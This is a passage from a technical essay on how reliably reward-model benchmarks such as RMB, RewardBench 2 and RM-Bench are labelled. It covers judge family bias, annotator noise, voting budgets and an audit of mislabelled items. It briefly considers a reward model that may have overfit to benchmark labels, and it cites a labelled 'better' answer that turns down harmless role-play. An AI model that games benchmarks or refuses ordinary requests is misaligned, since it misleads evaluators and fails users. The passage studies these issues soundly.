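The effect can be large. Suppose a judge's labels are right on 85% of pairs, and reward models X and Y are each right on 80%. X's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

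0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

Y is related to the judge and repeats two-thirds of its mistakes, so both are wrong on 10% of pairs. Y's other mistakes fall on another 10%, where the label is right. That leaves 75% on which both are right:

0.75 + 0.10 = 85%

Y beats X by 14 points, although the two are equally accurate.

LLM judges do favour answers from their own family of models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers by other models from the same four families. No judge assessed its own output. The obvious measure of bias, how much better a judge rates its own family than the others, turned out to be misleading because some families write better answers:

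| Answers from | Share of wins from same-family judge | Same judge's average for other families | Average share of wins from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Compared with judges from other model families, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points, the Llama judge by 3.4 and the Gemma judge by 8.4. Without this comparison, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks neutral, but judges from other families also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

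Familiarity may explain part of the bias, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and GPT-4o leads its overall ranking. To test whether the choice of judge matters, Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus and compared both with unanimous human choices. On helpfulness, the two judges agreed with people about equally often (84.7% for GPT-4 and 85.4% for Claude). On harmlessness, GPT-4 reached 97.6% and Claude 87.1%, so the paper's conclusion that the results align holds for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

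GPT-4o's results show the same split, leading RMB on harmlessness but not on helpfulness. This could be due to circularity, or GPT models could really be better at judging harm. GPT-4's closer agreement with people supports the second explanation. However, Zhou and colleagues had refined their procedure against human labels during development, which may have favoured GPT-4. Relabelling RMB with Claude and comparing the two rankings would help settle the question.

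*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge AI-written research reports, addresses the problem openly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports, and neither is among the 19 models tested. Three annotators with PhD-level training also ranked the reports independently, and the designers dropped any case they couldn't agree on. The paper also notes that conventional reward models, which it treats as unrelated to the judges, rank consistently across the benchmark's parts.

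The human rankings are the most convincing of these safeguards. Excluding the judge itself protects less, because the paper also tests models with ties to the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash is closely related to one judge, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the other judge and helped with some early scoring.

Conventional reward models aren't necessarily independent either, because many are trained on labels from a language model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of language models, where a judge overrates models trained on text from models related to the judge. RewardBench 2 may have a version of this problem, because GPT-4o helped to label its factuality domain and also picked the winners in the roughly 270,000 pairs of the Tulu preference data. For each of five smaller starting models, the best reward model trained on Tulu data scored 8.5 to 12.9 points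 higher on factuality than the best one trained on Skywork data. The Tulu data may teach more about factual mistakes, but some of the gap could come from learning to match GPT-4o's judgments of accuracy.

Even the same model can judge inconsistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had agreed with the label of every factuality item kept in RewardBench 2, yet it scored only 73.3% on that domain when Malik and colleagues tested it as an LLM judge. Its task during labelling was to find the most accurate answer, whereas in the test it was to pick the best answer or rate each one.

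LLM judges tested on RMB face a similar mismatch, because their instructions mention helpfulness in general but not the five features behind the labels. *DeepResearch RewardBench* analysed 52 wrong judgments and found that 63.5% came from judges using criteria outside the rubric. A low score can therefore mean either that a model judges badly or that it applied a reasonable standard different from the designers'.

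### Should the label mean "liked" or "correct"?

Frick and colleagues take PPE's labels from user votes and automatic checks instead of LLM judges or expert annotators. They argue that when an LLM judge labels answers and a few people verify them, the benchmark reflects that small group's preferences. Votes from thousands of users spread the influence more widely, and automatic checks aren't affected by an answer's style.

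Malik and colleagues avoid preference labels, whether from people or from language models, because they are subjective. Developers try to raise their benchmark scores, so they would all end up tuning their reward models to the tastes of whoever supplied the labels. Labels based on correctness avoid this problem because whether a sum is right, for example, doesn't depend on who judges it.

PPE and RewardBench 2 disagree mainly about open-ended requests, since half of PPE's approach also relies on correctness. Neither benchmark fully avoids the bias that its paper criticizes. PPE's votes reflect the tastes of people who visit a chatbot-comparison site. RewardBench 2 relies on GPT-4o's judgment for two of its largest domains, and people checked every item in only one of them.

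Each choice also limits what the benchmark can cover. PPE can include almost any request, but its votes are little help in judging content that users can't assess, such as the legal claim in answer B. RewardBench 2 would be better at catching that claim, but it has no test of tone.

Written criteria can miss qualities that people recognise easily. Yang and colleagues had lawyers assess the same AI-written documents by scoring them against a rubric and by choosing the better of two. The choices matched the intended order of quality more reliably than the scores did, and took less than half the time. *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that people who test LLM judges should at least specify which qualities take priority and how to resolve trade-offs between them. For the landlord message, that would mean deciding whether a firm tone can make up for 30 extra words.

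Whether labels record what users liked or what was correct affects which reward model looks best. Across 14 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of about 0.81 with scores on PPE's correctness tests, but only about 0.46 with scores on PPE's votes. The correlation with the votes rises to 0.89 across 17 models when three deliberately bad ones are included. Those three were trained on data with flipped labels, and any reasonable benchmark would put them last. The votes separate the other 14 by only four points, so noise may explain some of the weaker correlation. Still, a developer choosing among decent reward models could easily pick a different one depending on which kind of label the benchmark uses.

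## How reliable are human preference labels, and what does wider coverage cost?

People mislabel preference pairs even when they try hard, because they misread an answer, change their minds from one day to the next, or have to pick between two answers that seem equally good. Label noise means labels that differ from the judgment they should record. It affects coverage because a designer with a fixed budget can spend it on new kinds of request or on more reliable labels for the existing ones. The new kinds are also often harder to judge.

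### What agreement figures measure

The agreement rate between two annotators is the share of items on which they choose the same answer. For preference labels it usually tops out at 70 to 80%, according to Zhou and colleagues. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so researchers often report a chance-corrected figure, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

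If annotators choose between two answers and pick each position half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. An agreement rate of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa is undefined when all annotators give every item the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), which tests when a chatbot should apply a preference it has stored, two annotators agreed that all 400 preferences they checked were still valid. Chance agreement was therefore also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. Reporting raw agreement alongside kappa, as *PairPref* does, preserves the result.

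An agreement rate can depend more on how ties are treated than on the annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them called a tie. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found much lower agreement than the 80% that the well-known MT-Bench paper reported between language models and people. It explains that the 80% leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts, and that including them lowers it to about 60%. If annotators used all the options equally often, these rates would correspond to a kappa of 0.6 without ties and 0.4 with them.

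People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal details. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of comparisons (51 of 75). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

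Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points on the 68.0% and about 22 points on the difference between strong and slight preferences. A change to "about the same" also seems to count as a different choice, so fewer than 32% of the choices may have reversed. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, which should be easier than guessing what a stranger wanted.

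The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgments in which participants had preferred one answer. These labels are probably more reliable, but the test no longer covers weak preferences.

### RMB's check of 200 pairs

Zhou and colleagues sampled 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench and had three students choose the better answer in each, with no ties allowed. The table shows how often the students agreed with one another and with each benchmark's labels, which came from GPT-4 in RMB.

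| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| RMB's labels and the annotators | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| RewardBench's labels and the annotators | 74.8% | 89.1% |
| The annotators with one another | 70% | 86% |

RMB covers many more scenarios than RewardBench, but this doesn't seem to have made its helpfulness labels less reliable than RewardBench's. The comparison may make RMB's labels look more reliable than they are, though, because the annotators had read GPT-4's own criteria before choosing.

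On harmlessness, RMB's agreement is 11 points lower than RewardBench's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of answers being compared. RewardBench's harmlessness pairs contain a refusal and a harmful answer, which most people can tell apart. RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless but one offers more useful guidance, which is a finer judgment. On this reading, agreement is lower because RMB tests a distinction that RewardBench leaves out.

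If RMB's harmlessness pairs were simply hard to judge, the student annotators should have disagreed with one another too, yet they agreed 86% of the time. This suggests they shared a standard and GPT-4 applied a somewhat different one, perhaps giving more credit for guidance. But the 86% may also include the easier RewardBench pairs.

Sample size is another concern because Zhou and colleagues don't report how they divided the pairs. If each figure in the first two rows is based on 100 pairs, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. If each is based on 50, the margin is about 14 points and the gap could be due to chance.

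The result is also hard to reconcile with their separate check, in which GPT-4 matched 97.6% of the harmlessness choices that three annotators made unanimously. Three people who agree with one another 86% of the time are unanimous on 79% of pairs. If GPT-4 matched nearly all of those, its overall agreement would be at least 84%, well above 78.0%. The sample in the separate check may have contained easier pairs.

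### How noise hides a difference between reward models

Suppose each label has the same probability e of being wrong, regardless of which answer the reward models prefer. A reward model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from another's removes the first e:

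measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If a quarter of labels are wrong, a four-point lead looks like a two-point lead.

Wrong labels leave the random variation around that gap almost unchanged. Only pairs on which the two models choose different answers affect the gap, and a wrong label credits such a pair to the other model without changing the number of these pairs. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap (1 − 2e) times as large with the same reliability takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many items.

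The next table applies this to two reward models that disagree on 20% of pairs, where one is truly four percentage points more accurate. The last column gives the number of independent items at which the expected lead equals its 95% margin of error. With that many items, the lead would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so a careful designer would want more.

| Labels that are wrong (e) | Measured gap | Items needed, compared with perfect labels | Items needed |
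|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 points | 1 | 480 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 750 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1,334 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 4 | 1,921 |
| 35% | 1.2 | 11.1 | 5,336 |

Harder scenarios therefore need more items. If moving from homework questions to personal advice raises e from 0.20 to 0.35, the designer needs four times as many items to detect the same difference between reward models.

Nobody observes e directly, but agreement rates give an estimate. Two annotators who make independent mistakes at the same rate agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives:

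2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

With two equally used options, the left side also equals kappa. If each label is one person's choice, a benchmark whose annotators have a kappa of 0.4 therefore needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many items as one with perfect labels.

| Judgments | Agreement | Implied error | Items needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB's annotators, harmlessness | 86% | 8% | 1.4 |
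| Repeat choices, strong preferences | 73.9% | 15% | 2.1 |
| RMB's annotators, helpfulness | 70% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Repeat choices, all | 68.0% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Repeat choices, slight preferences | 58.6% | 29% | 5.8 |

A reward model can legitimately score above the rate at which human annotators agree with each other. If 18% of labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score 82%, even though two annotators would agree only 70% of the time.

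By the same reasoning, the annotators' agreement with GPT-4 and with one another suggests that roughly 10% of RMB's helpfulness labels and 17% of its harmlessness labels are wrong. Three of these annotators voting on each helpfulness pair would get 9% wrong, about the same as GPT-4. The helpfulness estimate is probably too optimistic, since the annotators read GPT-4's criteria and may have shared some of its mistakes as a result.

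Error rates do differ between kinds of item, although a rise from 0.20 to 0.35 is large. The human agreement rates of 66% and 79% on RMB's least and most clear-cut pairs imply error rates of about 22% and 12%, so the difficult pairs need 1.8 times as many items. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. They used an automatic tool to look for suspect labels in five public preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, but the range is too wide for one noise rate to suit every benchmark.

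When label error rates differ between scenarios, they also change how much each scenario counts toward the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of advice and homework items, with 35% of the advice labels wrong and 20% of the homework labels. Reward model A is truly six points better on advice, and B is four points better on homework, so A is one point better overall. The measured gaps are 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points on advice and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 on homework, which puts B ahead by 0.3 points overall. Each advice item has counted half as much as each homework item. A designer who knows the error rates can correct this by dividing each scenario's gap by (1 − 2e), where e is its error rate, but this increases the sampling error by the same factor.

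### More prompts or more votes?

A designer can also reduce e by asking several people about each pair and taking the majority. For three voters who each err with probability e, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

error of three votes = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

If e is 0.25, this gives 15.6%, and the same calculation for five voters gives 10.4%. Better labels mean fewer items, but each item uses more votes.

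| Votes per pair | Wrong labels | Items needed, compared with perfect labels | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1.6 | 8.0 |

Equal precision requires votes in the ratio 4 to 6.3 to 8.0. If new prompts and answers are free, it is cheapest to collect one vote on as many pairs as possible. Adding only a second vote doesn't help in a forced choice, because breaking ties with a coin toss leaves the error rate unchanged.

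Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a fixed number of noisy labels for finding the better of two classifiers, collecting one label each for more items works better than taking majority votes on fewer. A classifier here is a program that sorts items into two categories, and a reward model choosing between two answers does much the same thing. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rankings based on human ratings were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents.

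New items usually cost something, though. Let c be the cost of producing a prompt with two answers, measured in votes. With k votes per item, the cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to (c + k) / (1 − 2eₖ)², where eₖ is the error that remains after k votes. For an individual error rate of 25%, the relative costs are:

| Cost of making an item | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
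| Nothing | **4.0** | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 1 vote | **8.0** | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 votes | 12.0 | **10.6** | 11.1 |
| 5 votes | 24.0 | 16.9 | **15.9** |

Collecting three votes per item becomes cheaper than collecting one when making an item costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a vote, and five becomes cheaper than three at about 3.1 times. PPE's use of single votes makes sense because Chatbot Arena visitors supply both the prompt and the vote. Paying someone to check every prompt costs roughly as much as one vote per item, and writing prompts by hand would cost more.

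The break-even point also depends on the scenario. If 10% of individual votes are wrong, single votes remain cheapest until an item costs as much as about 4.1 votes. If 35% are wrong, three votes per pair are already better when an item costs as much as 0.8 votes. A benchmark with a wide range of scenarios should therefore probably collect more votes per pair on advice than on homework.

### When the calculation doesn't hold

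The budget example assumes that every pair has one better answer, that every voter is equally likely to get any pair wrong, and that voters err independently of one another and of the reward models. It also treats every item as a separate prompt.

Real pairs differ in difficulty, which can make extra votes much less useful. Suppose every annotator labels the same easy half of the pairs correctly and guesses at random on the hard half. The average error rate is still 25%, but adding votes won't reduce it, because the majority will still be wrong on about half of the hard pairs. Extra votes do identify the hard pairs, so a designer could drop them or record a tie.

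Voters also have habits that carry over across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated ratings with and without these habits. Including them raised the budget needed for a reliable comparison, and on one dataset of toxic comments the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. So 200 labels from three people contain less information than 200 labels from 200 people, which is another reason for caution about RMB's check.

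Some studies recommend far more votes per item than this calculation does. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than spreading the responses over more items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for each of its datasets on at least one measure, and that the plan needing the fewest ratings nearly always used more than ten raters per item.

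The disagreement is mostly about what the test should measure. Pandita and colleagues report that extra raters help most with measures that depend on the full spread of responses. Pairwise accuracy uses only the winner, so it treats a 6 to 4 vote the same as a 10 to 0 vote. A company that wants to know how many users an answer will annoy needs the split, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* criticises the common practice of discarding it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, keep the split by training on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Keeping it matters most when it reflects a lasting difference in taste rather than error.

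### Biases that voters share

Majority voting makes labels more accurate when people make different mistakes, but less accurate when most people make the same one. Suppose 60% of people choose a long, padded answer over a better short one. A single vote is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%, and the error rate approaches 100% as more voters are added.

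Voters' bias toward longer answers can reverse a ranking of reward models. In a hypothetical benchmark, the better answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. Voters choose wrongly in 10% of the pairs where the better answer is longer and 60% of those where it is shorter. One reward model ignores length and is right on 80% of both kinds of pairs. Another favors long answers, so it is right on 95% of the pairs where the better answer is longer and 55% of those where it is shorter.

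| | Model that ignores length | Model that likes length | Lead of the model that likes length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 75.0% | −5.0 points |
| Measured with one vote per pair | 59.0% | 67.5% | +8.5 |
| Measured with five votes per pair | 59.3% | 71.2% | +11.9 |
| Measured with unlimited votes | 50.0% | 70.0% | +20.0 |

More prompts wouldn't help either. They would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer.

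High agreement can't rule out this problem, because voters with the same bias agree with one another. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and compared the average preferences. The reliability was 0.966 when the advertisements were unmarked and 0.975 when they were marked as advertising, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that averages over many noisy votes are stable. But if everyone in the sample liked long answers, both halves would share that bias and the reliability would still be high.

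The same caution applies to language models, which often agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 prompts was close to 80% between people and above 90% between language models. The two language models in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same verdict 82% of the time, against 44% for the human annotators. Models may agree more because they make fewer careless errors, or because similar training data gave them the same tendencies. In the study of chatbot memory, LLM judges and reward models chose the personalised answer substantially more often than users did, so adding more of these judges would have strengthened the bias towards personalised answers.

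Designers can address a known bias when they choose which answers to compare. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered preference pairs by their difference in length and number of emojis, to stop the reward model from learning these features instead of quality. This method works only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

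### What repeated annotation has shown

Nie and colleagues also tested the value of repeated labels. Three annotators judged which of two replies in a conversation was more engaging. The team trained reward models on different versions of these labels and evaluated each model on two test sets. One used a label drawn at random from the three for each pair, and the other kept only the pairs on which all three agreed.

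| Training labels | Accuracy on random single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training raised accuracy by about four points on the unanimous pairs, but by almost nothing when measured with single labels. A second type of reward model, which reads both answers together, gained 5.0 to 5.8 points on unanimous labels and 1.5 to 2.4 on single ones. Nie and colleagues conclude that repeated annotation is essential for measuring improvement.

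However, the reward model trained on one random label per pair did as well on the unanimous pairs as the one trained only on unanimous labels. Training combines evidence from many pairs, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for factual tasks, because they measured how engaging replies were.

Random noise explains only part of the difference between the two tests. If each annotator errs 25% of the time, a gain measured on single labels should be a little over half as large as one measured on unanimous labels, but in this experiment it was about a quarter as large on average. The annotators may have erred more often than that, or training may have helped little on the pairs they disagreed on. In the second case, the unanimous test overstates the improvement users would see.

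The experiment also doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt, because its two tests didn't cost the same. Collecting only the labels used in the single-label test would have cost a third as much, and the savings could have paid for more pairs. The measured gain would still have been small, but its margin of error would have been narrower.

Keeping only unanimous pairs also makes inefficient use of three votes. If each voter is wrong 25% of the time, all three agree on 44% of pairs, and 3.6% of those labels are wrong. A designer would have to make about 25% more items, each with three votes, to match the precision of taking the majority. Dropping split pairs makes sense if neither answer is better in most of them. Otherwise, it requires more items and votes and removes the close calls from the benchmark.

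Zhou and colleagues tried a cheaper way to repeat judgements, using language models as the voters. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B each judged every RMB helpfulness pair ten times, and the pair's confidence, c, was the share of the 20 votes that went to the more popular answer. A reward model earned c points for choosing the labelled answer and 1 − c for choosing the other, so uncertain pairs counted for less.

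Zhou and colleagues found that the weighted ranking was no better than the original at predicting how well the reward models picked answers in best-of-N sampling. They suspect that the weighting made the test too easy by reducing the influence of pairs that separate strong reward models from weak ones.

The weights may also partly measure agreement with the models that cast the votes. All 16 models listed scored higher on pairs after the weighting, but the two voting models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, gained the most, at 4.7 points each. This could be a coincidence, since GPT-4o did not vote and gained 4.5 points. The 20 votes were probably worth much less than votes from 20 different people, because ten verdicts from one model mostly repeat the same biases.

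## How many benchmark labels are wrong, and how are the errors found?

Agreement rates suggest how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. Finding the wrong labels by reading every item would be slow, because a large benchmark has thousands of items, many with long or technical answers. It is quicker to have existing models answer the items first, and then read only those where the pattern of answers looks suspicious.

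Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test reward models and LLM judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers to hard questions. The other three are multiple-choice exams: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions written by experts) and versions of the maths tests MATH and GSM8K. In a preference pair, the official answer is the chosen response.

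### Do stronger models move towards the official answer?

If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, turns this idea into a measurement. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel use a version with four numbers per item:

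P(model picks the official answer) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and its steepness is a. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model picks the official answer, about 50% if it guesses between two answers. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model picks it, which should be close to 1 if the label is right.

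Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities, using 16,300 items on which better models tend to do better. They then keep the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0:

score = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

A positive score flags the item, because it means the models' answers better fit a pattern in which strong models reject the official answer. The next table shows the two curves for an invented preference pair with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5.

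| Model's ability | Chance of picking the official answer if d = 1 | Same chance if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 56% | 44% |
| 0 (average) | 75% | 25% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 1% |

Suppose the weak model picks the official answer and the other two reject it. The probability of this result is about 0.1% under the first curve (0.56 × 0.25 × 0.01) and 33% under the second (0.44 × 0.75 × 0.99), so the item looks faulty.

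One of Land and Bikel's real examples is a hard but correctly labelled question from MATH. Many models get it wrong, but the ceiling of 1 still fits better, so the score is negative. A faulty item from RM-Bench asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts, of even and odd palindromes. The chosen answer ends by returning "(evenCount, oddCount)", which looks right, but JavaScript returns only the second number, while the rejected answer returns both. This item scored 0.385, among the highest of the published examples.

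A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the official answer, does nearly as well. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% have wrong labels, compared with 95% for the full method. Both methods need a good range of models. When the full method uses 29 models instead of 114, the share of wrong labels in its top 100 falls from 98% to 90%, and with seven models it falls to 71%.

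### How many items did the audit flag?

Before the main analysis, Land and Bikel set aside 1,822 items, mostly ones on which every language model gave the same answer. They flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. The table adds up their counts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items analysed | Flagged | Range across its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 (4.0%) | Under 1% (Reasoning) to 13% (Chat) |
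| RewardBench 2, without ties | 1,373 | 139 (10.1%) | 7% (safety) to 21% (precise instruction following) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 (6.5%) | 1% (normal maths) to 32% (hard chat) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 (8.7%) | 3% (coding) to 14% (knowledge) |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 (3.6%) | |
| MATH and GSM8K | 6,157 | 26 (0.4%) | |

These flags mark suspected errors. Land and Bikel checked the labels with GPT-5.4, which classified 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The 95% figure for the top 200 counts only wrong labels, not subjective items. The flags become less reliable further down the list. About 93% of the top half are wrong or subjective, which implies about 69% of the bottom half.

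Three per cent of the 18,290 unflagged items is about 550 items with wrong or debatable labels, and the flagged list contains about 710 more. On these figures, roughly 6.6% of all items have such labels, and the audit missed more than 40% of them.

Every language model rejected the official answer on 27 of the items set aside. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective.

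### How far can the verdicts be trusted?

GPT-5.4 read each item along with arguments from up to three strong models on each side. The method looks for items on which strong models reject the label, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so it may agree with the flags for the wrong reasons. Removing it from the panel of 114 barely changed the ranking of items (a rank correlation of 0.999), so the ranking didn't depend on its answers. This check can't rule out a bias that most of the panel shares.

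Land and Bikel read every item on the list that scored above 0.05, except those in GPQA, a total of 522 by their counts. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real failures but sometimes supported a label when "subjective" would have been fairer. In one case, it apparently relied on other models' miscounts of palindromes.

GPQA offers a rough test of how often the method flags correct labels. Land and Bikel treated all its labels as correct because experts had validated the questions, but the method still flagged six of the 165. On these six, weak models seem to guess while strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer. The method can't distinguish this pattern from a bad label, so it will be least reliable on questions where experts still outperform models.

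A shared preference for detailed answers matters most in RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, which pair a short correct answer with a longer, formatted one containing planted errors. The audit flagged 32% of these comparisons, compared with 13% when the two answers match in style. In several cases, the short answer barely answers the question. One user asked for an escargot recipe, and the chosen answer summarises the dish in a sentence, while the rejected one gives ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature. Preferring the full recipe seems reasonable to me, even if it contains a small mistake. Low scores on these comparisons therefore partly reflect a sensible preference, and they overstate how much reward models favour style over substance.

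### Why are the labels wrong?

Many errors come from rules that label an answer without anyone judging its quality. For example, the AlpacaEval items in RewardBench's Chat category come from a set of prompts and language-model answers that has no preference labels. The designers took two models with very different win rates and labelled the stronger model's answer as chosen. Lambert and colleagues say they checked such semi-automatic pairs by hand, but errors got through. All 15 Chat items that Land and Bikel list above their reading threshold come from AlpacaEval rather than MT Bench.

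In one of these items, the user asks the chatbot to play a climber on the summit of Everest and describe the view and the climber's emotions. The chosen answer begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, and the rejected one plays the role. In another, the user asks for a correction of a garbled message about a credit card. The rejected answer is a clean correction, while the chosen one adds a list of ten explanations and introduces new mistakes.

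Labels can also be wrong when the rejected answer was written for an altered version of the prompt. In a RewardBench item, someone asks why their 3D prints come loose and how to prevent it. The rejected answer gives five practical remedies, such as glue and a hotter bed. The other answer is vaguer, with advice like using a "compatible" material, but it is labelled as better because it was written for the real prompt. RewardBench 2's focus domain uses a similar method, and the audit flagged 10% of that domain.

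Automatic tests also miss bugs, as with the JavaScript function. In RewardBench 2, human reviewers also checked every item in the precise instruction following domain, yet it has the highest share of flagged items in the benchmark. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, because models can prefer a fluent answer that breaks the rule.

Other errors come from the source dataset. One GSM8K question says that Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The official answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. Another error is in a JudgeBench question about how far a hawk's prey travels after being dropped. The question began as a calculus exercise with the correct answer 209.1 metres. In the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it became a ten-option question with 198.7 marked as correct. JudgeBench took the question from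 there, so its version has the same mistake. Both answers in the JudgeBench pair are wrong, but a reward model gets credit for preferring 198.7.

RM-Bench can multiply a single error, because it makes nine comparisons from each prompt. Its 596 flagged items therefore represent fewer separate mistakes.

The remaining items have no single best answer. One RM-Bench pair contains two identical Rust functions with different text around them. One RewardBench pair consists of a plain slogan and a poetic one for an environmental charity. Land and Bikel argue that such pairs can still be useful in training but make poor test items, because the benchmark treats each label as correct.

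### The reward model that matched the wrong labels

Most of the six reward models in the audit behaved much like the language models on flagged preference items, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched the official answer on 78% of those items, against 38% for its peers. It leads RewardBench 2 but came last in the discrepancy competition. It also had the highest scores of any conventional reward model on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench in *Skill-RM*'s (2026) comparison.

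This difference could account for a good part of the model's lead on RewardBench 2. The audit flagged a tenth of the benchmark, so if the same 40-point gap applies to those items, it adds about four points to the model's score. The model scores 84.1, which is 7.4 points ahead of QRM-Gemma-2-27B, so it would still lead without those four points. However, if it has learned the benchmark's labels, it may also have gained on items with correct labels, where the advantage would be hard to detect.

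Land and Bikel suggest accidental contamination or overfitting to public benchmarks as possible explanations. They add that a model could share a benchmark's labelling habits for other reasons. They couldn't check for overlap with the benchmarks because the training data for this generation of models are not public.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and, to prevent contamination, removing any pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. A later check for matches as short as five words or word pieces, in the answers as well as the prompts, found no real contamination. These checks make direct copying less likely, but they wouldn't catch a paraphrased item or training pairs labelled by the same faulty rule as the benchmark.

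An earlier case shows that training on prompts that overlap with a benchmark doesn't necessarily raise scores. The RewardBench team told Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Skywork-Reward*) that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. When they removed these prompts and retrained their two models, the RewardBench scores went up by 0.5 and 0.6 points.

The developers trained the newer model, which is based on Llama, on the same 26 million pairs as a Qwen model of the same size. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, however, the Llama model scores 86.5% and the Qwen model scores 70.1%. If leaked items were the whole explanation, the Qwen model should have benefited too, unless it memorised less. Comparing the whole series on the flagged items would help to distinguish between these explanations.

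### When the auditors disagree

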